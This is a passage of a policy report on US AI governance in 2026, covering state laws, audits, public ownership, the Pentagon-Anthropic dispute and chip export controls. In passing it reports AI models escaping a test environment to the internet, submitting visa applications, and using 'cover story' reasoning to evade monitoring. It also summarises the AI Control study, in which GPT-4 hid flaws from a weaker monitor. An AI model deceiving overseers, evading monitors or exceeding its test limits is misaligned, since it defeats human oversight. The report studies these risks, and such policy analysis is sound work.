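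*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), that started the 120-day period for its report, which is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The president's science advisers will write a separate study of AI's risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity, and in "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

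Its most practical project is a reporting system, to be built by Michael, that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The four leaders had just dealt with their first case, an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. They warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, though they had no statute that punished either. Companies still have some reason to take the warning seriously, because after the June export order no developer can assume that the administration will limit itself to persuasion.

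When the cryptography findings became public in December, Clayton reminded the companies of their commitment to act responsibly under the Accord. The Accord's text describes controls on models and audits of those controls, but not what a company should do when a model makes a dangerous discovery.

### Binding duties in three states

State laws do impose legal duties, and California's explicitly covers internal use.

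| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, send the state summaries of internal-use risks, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Not required |
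| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two | Every year from 2028 |

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the European Union can fine a developer at least 3%.

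The California law requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential, so researchers and other governments cannot compare them with the company's public statements. The office relies on the company's own assessments, and the law gives the office no power to stop internal use.

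California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Most of its categories require injury or death. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The "cover story" reasoning that Mills's sources described might qualify, but the company is the first to judge whether the risk has increased. A mathematical weakness that a model discovers on request fits none of the categories, so the law gave California no clear right to be told about the cryptography findings.

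The Illinois law is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If Anthropic keeps up its 2026 pace, it will launch five or six more versions of its most capable model before the audit requirement begins.

### Disclosing AI's part in AI research

None of these laws requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI. In October Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the aim as giving the government a closer look at AI's role in that work while Clayton's task force decides how to deal with developers.

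The value of such a rule would depend on what companies had to measure. The share of code that AI writes is easy to report but can be misleading. Suppose writing code used to take up 30% of a project, and AI now writes 90% of the code in almost no time. The project then takes 73% as long as before, so research is about 1.4 times faster even though coding is about ten times faster. If AI also chooses and runs the experiments, research could speed up much more with the same share of AI-written code. Regulators would learn more from how long similar projects take from year to year, and from a list of the decisions that models make without a person's approval.

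Companies would object that this information reveals their research methods to competitors. Filing it confidentially would address most of that concern, but the public would then have to trust officials to notice a sudden acceleration and respond.

### What an auditor can establish

An auditor can check a company's controls without being able to explain its model. Before the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI's monitor of its model's written reasoning was not running, and staff let a test continue after an alarm. An auditor could have found the first fault by checking which monitors were switched on, and the second by tracing a sample of alarms to see how staff responded.

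Auditors can also measure how well a monitor works by planting staged violations in a model's ordinary work. By the rule of three, if an auditor plants 60 violations and the monitor catches them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would catch at least about 95% of similar violations. That estimate doesn't cover violations unlike the staged ones, and a capable model may find a way to misbehave that the auditor did not think to stage.

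In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues took a tougher approach by treating the strong model as an opponent. They had GPT-4 hide flaws in programs it wrote, and used GPT-3.5, a weaker model they trusted more, to pick out suspicious programs for a limited number of human checks. Their best combinations of checks did much better than simple ones. An auditor could run the same kind of exercise on a company's internal controls and report how often the strong model evaded them. The method becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the strong model and its weaker monitor grows, and the gap that Mills's sources describe is already large.

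No audit can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, for the same reasons that a licensing test cannot. An auditor at OpenAI or Anthropic last summer would have had little reason to predict an attack on a particular kind of cryptography. But a good auditor could have asked whether the company tested its models for code-breaking, who would find out if one succeeded, and how quickly they would tell the government. If the NSA requires security clearances for such work, auditors and board members will also need them to examine the most dangerous findings.

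A sensible audit report would describe which controls worked over a given period and how the auditor tested them. Financial auditors similarly give "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts are free of serious errors, but do not promise that the company will survive.

### Who pays the auditor

The Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company. The best-known example of this danger is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Congress then barred auditors from selling most other services to the listed companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect the auditors.

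In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested a remedy. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the result does not show which of them mattered most.

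The Gujarat checks would be harder to repeat on AI companies, because technicians can measure a chimney's smoke a second time with the same instrument, but two skilled evaluators may reasonably disagree about a model. Random assignment also needs a large pool of auditors, and few organisations can do this work now. Some of them already help companies run their tests. Irregular, for example, supplied the test environment from which Anthropic's models reached the internet. Such a firm should not later audit the controls that failed. A central fund would still be a cheap improvement on the Accord, because the companies could pay the same money without choosing who receives it.

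### Examiners who work on site

The US government stations its own staff at the largest banks and at every operating nuclear power plant, in addition to the companies' own auditors and contractors. Bank examiners can see all of a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally has at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and they can go anywhere on the site. It moves them after no more than seven years so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect. The industries pay for most of this through compulsory fees, which they owe whatever the examiners and inspectors find.

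Examiners who work on site can still miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office, although about 65 federal examiners worked at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important data about the trades out of its routine reports, and that the examiners had not followed up when the bank reported breaches of its risk limits. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. NRC inspectors had known about signs of the leak, including filters that kept clogging, but had not recognised what they meant.

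A resident examiner would nonetheless suit internal AI use better than a yearly audit. An examiner with access to OpenAI's alarms could have learned of the June warning the same day and asked why the test was still running. The examiner could also have told officials about the cryptography findings without waiting for the companies to decide.

The examiner would need written limits to enforce, however. A nuclear plant's licence contains limits on matters such as temperature and pressure, and rules for when the operators must shut the reactor down. An AI examiner who saw a worrying result would have no comparable limit to enforce unless a legislature or regulator wrote one. The government would also have to recruit people whom the companies can pay far more, and each new person with access to an unreleased model adds another way for its secrets to leak. An examiner at OpenAI or Anthropic would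 have a new model to understand every few months, while the NRC's inspectors can spend several years learning one reactor.

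## Public ownership and state direction of AI companies

A government examiner inside an AI company oversees a business that others own and run. In 2026 several American politicians proposed partial public ownership of AI companies, and some writers called for nationalising them. The fullest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the federal government the owner of the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of the plants that produced it.

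### Eight years of atomic monopoly

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five civilian members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. Private companies could mine uranium ore but needed a licence to sell it. They could not own plants that made fissile material, except for small research facilities. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making weapons or fissile material. The Act also restricted nearly all information on these subjects, whoever had produced it, and anyone who shared it intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

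Contractors did most of the work for the US Atomic Energy Commission. General Electric ran the commission's plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The government owned the plants, decided how much to produce and paid the costs, while the contractors supplied the managers and engineers.

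The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 relaxed the US government's monopoly on nuclear technology. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs, so secrecy had failed to keep the technology American. Both countries were also developing nuclear power, and American companies did not want to pay for reactors they could not own. The Act let companies build and run their own reactors under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission, but weapons remained a state monopoly. The government also kept ownership of the fissile fuel and leased it to companies until 1964, when Congress let them own it.

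Bringing atomic energy into public ownership in 1946 was easier for Congress than doing the same with AI would be. The army had built the plants during the war, so there were few private owners to buy out. Fissile material is also scarce. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) points out that a state can fence a reactor and inspect it, but AI consists of code and know-how that have already spread across borders. The same physical advantages made international ownership of nuclear plants conceivable, as in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

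### How much the public would own

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. A company that earned more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations would pay a one-time tax in shares, issuing new ones until the government held half. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would therefore issue another 100, halving each existing shareholder's stake.

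The government would get half of every class of share, including the special class with extra votes that founders often hold. A founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%, and the government would always have exactly 50%. It could then block any decision that needs a majority, but it could not pass one if all the other shareholders opposed it.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the votes and choose as many directors as those votes could elect. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the company's profits. The bill does not rank these goals, so it would not guide a director who had to choose between a safer release and keeping the company solvent.

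*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the shares are worth $7 trillion. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund, about $350 billion, on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing. The first payment could exceed $1,000 a person. However, the bill does not require the fund to sell shares to raise this money. Without sales, the cash would have to come mainly from dividends, and fast-growing companies often pay small dividends or none.

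The Trump administration's plans are much less definite. Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, reported in early June that the administration was discussing a stake in OpenAI but had not settled the details. President Trump spoke of a partnership with the American public. According to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), the Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had offered 5%, worth about $42.6 billion at its latest valuation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% and describes the shares as a donation to start a public wealth fund. If the government sold a 5% stake for $42.6 billion, it could make a one-time payment of about $125 to each American.

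Some proposals go further than Sanders's. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), the platform of Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, supports the 50% stake and would also have the public appoint or elect a majority of directors at frontier AI companies. According to Khanna, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, made a case for nationalisation in May, arguing that states should treat parts of the AI industry like nuclear weapons and central banks.

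| Proposal | Public stake | Say over the company | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of every class of share | Half the votes, and the directors they can elect | Direct payments and public services |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 1% to 5% | Not settled in the June talks | A public wealth fund |
| El-Sayed's plan | 50%, as in Sanders's bill | A majority of directors | A public dividend and public investment |
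| Baig and Annett's proposal | Full ownership of parts of the industry | Full control of those parts | A dividend for citizens |

None of these plans is close to becoming law. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the Sanders bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. A president could not easily nationalise a company without Congress either, because in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Sanders avoids this by calling the transfer a tax, but the companies would certainly challenge that label in court. If they won, the government would owe them roughly as much as it spends in a year.

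### Money without a say, and a say without money

A shareholder can receive income and some information. A large shareholder may also get board seats, and a director can normally see far more of a company's records than an ordinary investor. A special share, often called a golden share, carries a veto over decisions listed in the company's rules and need not carry a right to profits. Britain kept such shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s, including Rolls-Royce. A state that wants more control can put its own staff in charge.

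Suppose a government owns 10% of an AI company in non-voting shares. The company is worth $400 billion and pays $4 billion a year in dividends, so the government's stake is worth $40 billion and earns $400 million a year. If the managers then decide to publish the weights of their best model, and officials think this is dangerous, the government cannot use its shares to stop them. It may even profit if investors like the decision and the share price rises.

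Now suppose that the government has sold those shares and owns a single special share, which earns it no money however the company performs but lets it veto the publication of a frontier model's weights. The veto covers only what its terms list. If they do not mention internal use, the company can run the same model in its own laboratory without asking. The government also cannot use the veto to make the company do something, such as run another test.

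The Trump administration took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) report in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the stake is now worth five times what the government paid. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By contrast, it holds a golden share in US Steel that lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to wind down work at an Illinois plant, reportedly after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the president would use the veto.

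The US Steel model, in which the government holds a special share with a veto, is far more useful for controlling AI than the Intel model. A well-written special share could cover internal use, which most release rules miss, and require the company to report certain test results. It would work much like a licence that binds one company by contract. The government would still need good evidence before using the veto, and the company would have fewer protections than a licensing statute could give it.

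### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, tried to direct an AI company without owning any of it. In 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

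That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the model was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the company's restrictions.

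Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum, which relied on Anthropic having access to Claude after it was installed in national security systems. Lin found that Anthropic had no such access, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed to treat the company as essential to national security only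 days before he called it a threat.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that the 2018 supply chain law covers the risk that a supplier will alter a product to refuse a task, whatever the supplier's motive. When Anthropic said it had no "kill switch", Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law concerns sabotage and deception, not a contractor who openly enforces the terms of its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

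Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling still blocks the wider bans (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

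Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a serious argument for the Pentagon's side, because an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. It supports changing supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but does not explain why Hegseth also had to bar contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to defence.

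Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them first. President Biden used a different part of it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. A court might well let the government use the Act to get priority access to a model that a company already sells. It is much less certain that the government could use it to force a company to drop its terms of use or retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks. As a customer, the Pentagon was able to exclude Claude, but after seven months of conflict it still had not obtained Claude without the two limits.

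### Whether ownership would have given control

If the government had owned Anthropic in February, it could have quickly removed the two limits, but it would not have learned whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets. Amodei had based his objection about reliability on the company's training and testing of the model, and new owners would have had the same test results, with the same gaps.

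Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the appeals hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The judges treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon distrust its supplier, but it is also a reason to doubt that a public owner would control the model much better. A minister could order engineers to train a model that obeys the armed forces, but would have to rely on those engineers to say whether they had succeeded.

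The engineers could also leave if a government took control of an AI company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had full legal control of the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The Atomic Energy Commission's contractors could lose staff too, but an American nuclear engineer who wanted to make plutonium had no other lawful employer, whereas an AI researcher has several, some of them abroad.

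Sanders's Commission would start with little expertise of its own. Only one of its seven seats would require experience with AI systems, and nobody who had worked for a large AI company in the previous two years could join. That rule guards against conflicts of interest, but it excludes most people who have recently trained a frontier model. The Commission would have to hire advisers to provide the missing expertise.

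Public directors would still have some advantages over an outside regulator. They would see what a resident examiner would see, and they could also vote to pause a training run without proving that the company had broken a law. However, OpenAI's managers had the authority to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach and did not use it. Ownership gives the state the powers of those managers, so it helps most when the problem is a company's motives and least when nobody in the company has recognised the danger.

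### Owner and regulator at once

A government that profits from a company has a reason to treat it leniently. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government already buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, and cannot stay neutral if it also owns them (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

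The AEC's record supports DeHaven. In December 1949 staff at Hanford secretly released radioactive iodine over the surrounding country as a test, and people living there learned of it only in 1986. After 1954 the AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it favoured promotion, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

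Sanders's bill includes some protection against this. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, would serve five-year terms and would have to publish their votes, and the fund could not rescue a failing company. But the payments to citizens would create a conflict of interest that no ethics rule can remove. If delaying a model cut the fund's value by a tenth, the yearly payout would fall by about $35 billion, or roughly $100 a person, and voters would notice. A special share with no right to profits avoids this problem.

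Public ownership could also put too much power in one place. The president would choose all seven commissioners from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. If one party held the presidency and both chambers, the only limits on its choice would be the qualifications for each seat and a rule that no more than four commissioners belong to the same party. The bill lets the president remove commissioners only for neglect or misconduct, but the Supreme Court has recently struck down some similar protections.

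The Pentagon dispute illustrates this danger. Anthropic could refuse to allow mass surveillance because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and other customers. A state-owned laboratory could not have sued the government, and its staff could only have protested or resigned.

Supporters reply that power over AI is already concentrated among fewer people, none of them elected. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, says the alternative is to let a handful of billionaires decide the future. Wilkins and Tucker add that democracies in Europe and Asia own parts of large companies, such as Volkswagen and Renault, without abolishing their markets. These are reasonable answers to people who see any public stake as the end of capitalism, but they are a weaker defence of the 50% stake Sanders proposes. Norway's oil fund, which he cites as a model, is generally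 limited to 10% of a company's voting shares because Norway wanted to invest in companies without running them.

Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that public ownership would replace competition with political choices about which ideas to fund. He prefers ordinary taxes and general regulations. He is right at least that governments don't need ownership to raise the income, since a tax on profits could pay for the same dividend without putting officials on company boards. Khanna thinks that nationalised laboratories might produce safer AI, but that it would very likely also be slower and less capable.

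Some supporters want public ownership partly to slow AI progress. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to slow it down". With half the votes at every large American developer, the Commission could delay them all together, so that none lost ground to the others. But his bill forbids the Commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates how competing companies behave in the market, and a joint delay might break that rule. The delay would also not apply to foreign developers.

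## How chip export controls allocate computing power

A government can also influence AI developers it does not own, including foreign ones, by limiting the chips they can buy. The United States has tried this with China since October 2022. To decide whether to refuse an export licence, officials only need to know how fast the chips are, who is buying them and where they will go, so they can do it without understanding the models that the buyer would train.

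### Why chips are easier to control than models

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the first full case for governing AI through compute. Large training runs need thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them more easily than model weights. Officials can also count chips and measure their performance.

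Few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of those used for AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The US government can influence all three because its export law also covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The government can therefore see who can build frontier models, influence who builds them and when, and cut off buyers who break the rules.

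### From the first thresholds to the tiers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export licences, issued the first rule in October 2022. It required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded both of two limits, one on computing speed and one on how fast the chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed as fast as its best chip but had slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection limit, so the H800 also needed a licence, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip, the H20, to fit the new rule.

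The bureau also restricted the machines China would need to make its own chips. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* widened those controls in December 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

The Biden administration extended chip export controls to the whole world in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three tiers. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law summary, explains that 18 allies and partners could buy advanced chips without a licence, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could not use even the licence exception for small orders. Most other countries got a fixed allocation of computing power equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips up to 2027. The bureau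 explained in its guidance that chips it licensed would count against the host country's allocation unless it had approved the buyer as a trusted data-centre operator. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced closed models.

Chip companies and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For those 18 months, companies had to work out which parts of the unenforced rule still reflected government policy.

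Policy towards China changed faster. In April 2025 the administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip there, and that summer it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, for a 25% share.

### What an exporter must show

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, set the export terms for China that were in force in December 2026. The rule measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP) and memory bandwidth. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip processes. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Memory bandwidth is how fast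 the chip can read its stored data.

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth (limit 6,500 GB/s) | Licence policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

For a chip below both limits, the application goes through these steps:

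1. The exporter certifies that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to US customers.
2. The exporter describes the buyer's physical security and how the buyer will screen its own customers. It also lists any remote users based in China, Russia and several other countries, or owned by companies there.
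3. An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips to confirm their performance.
4. The bureau and other agencies approve or refuse the licence.

The second step is the hardest to check, because an exporter has to predict what a buyer will do. One company may own a data centre, another may own the chips inside it, and a third may rent the computing power. In October 2024, the bureau tried to simplify this for other countries by approving trusted data centres in advance, under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

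The laboratory test also helps the government collect its 25%, which *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* (Loveless) calls the "U.S. cut". The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, and the government can tax imports. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) reports that the government introduced higher tariffs alongside the rule, using the same performance thresholds.

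Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. That may be true, but the government now earns money from exports it is supposed to refuse when they are dangerous. It has the same conflict of interest as a government that owns shares in the companies it regulates.

### Two governments ration the same chips

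Export licence records are normally confidential. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the records for Nvidia and AMD chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, some to companies that the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

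Far fewer H200 chips reached China than the United States had permitted. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By mid-August the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). China was limiting imports with its own licences. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

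Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products in its third quarter. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number the US government had approved. Nvidia then stopped shipping them and left further sales out of its forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). For most of 2026, therefore, China's import policy probably limited legal sales more than the US export rule did.

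### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they inferred the total from press reports, online advertisements and industry sources. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for a large training run if one developer had them all.

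Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a country that does not need a licence, give false information about the final customer and ship the servers on. On 8 December 2025, American prosecutors unsealed a case against a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, notes that Trump announced the H200 sales the same day. A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, a small fraction of the middle estimate for 2024. Earlier in 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million.

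Chinese companies have also obtained advanced chips by ordering them from the factory under another name. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of silicon for AI chips that ended up with Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions. In January 2025 the bureau tightened the checks chip factories must make on their customers, in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

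### Rented chips

Chinese developers could use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. Providing computing power over a network was not an export under the same advisory opinions that cast doubt on the June order against Anthropic, so a data centre in Malaysia could legally rent a Chinese company chips that could not be shipped to China without a licence. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai company had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Jakarta.

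The bureau restricted such arrangements a year later, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House's China committee, said that China had exploited such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. At the rate assumed earlier for Anthropic's proposal, 760 chips would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is low enough to restrict rented training runs well below the frontier.

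Morrison Foerster describes several provisions against evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an owner who bought chips for local customers cannot freely switch to Chinese customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the customer is American.

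The rule still regulates computing power by regulating chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not fully overturn it. A Chinese company could still try to rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres. This arrangement would suit running finished models and small experiments better than one large training run, in which the chips have to exchange data constantly.

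The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau, which grants the licences and has to enforce the rule, therefore did not write it, and the announcement does not explain why.

### Jensen Huang before the Senate

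In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

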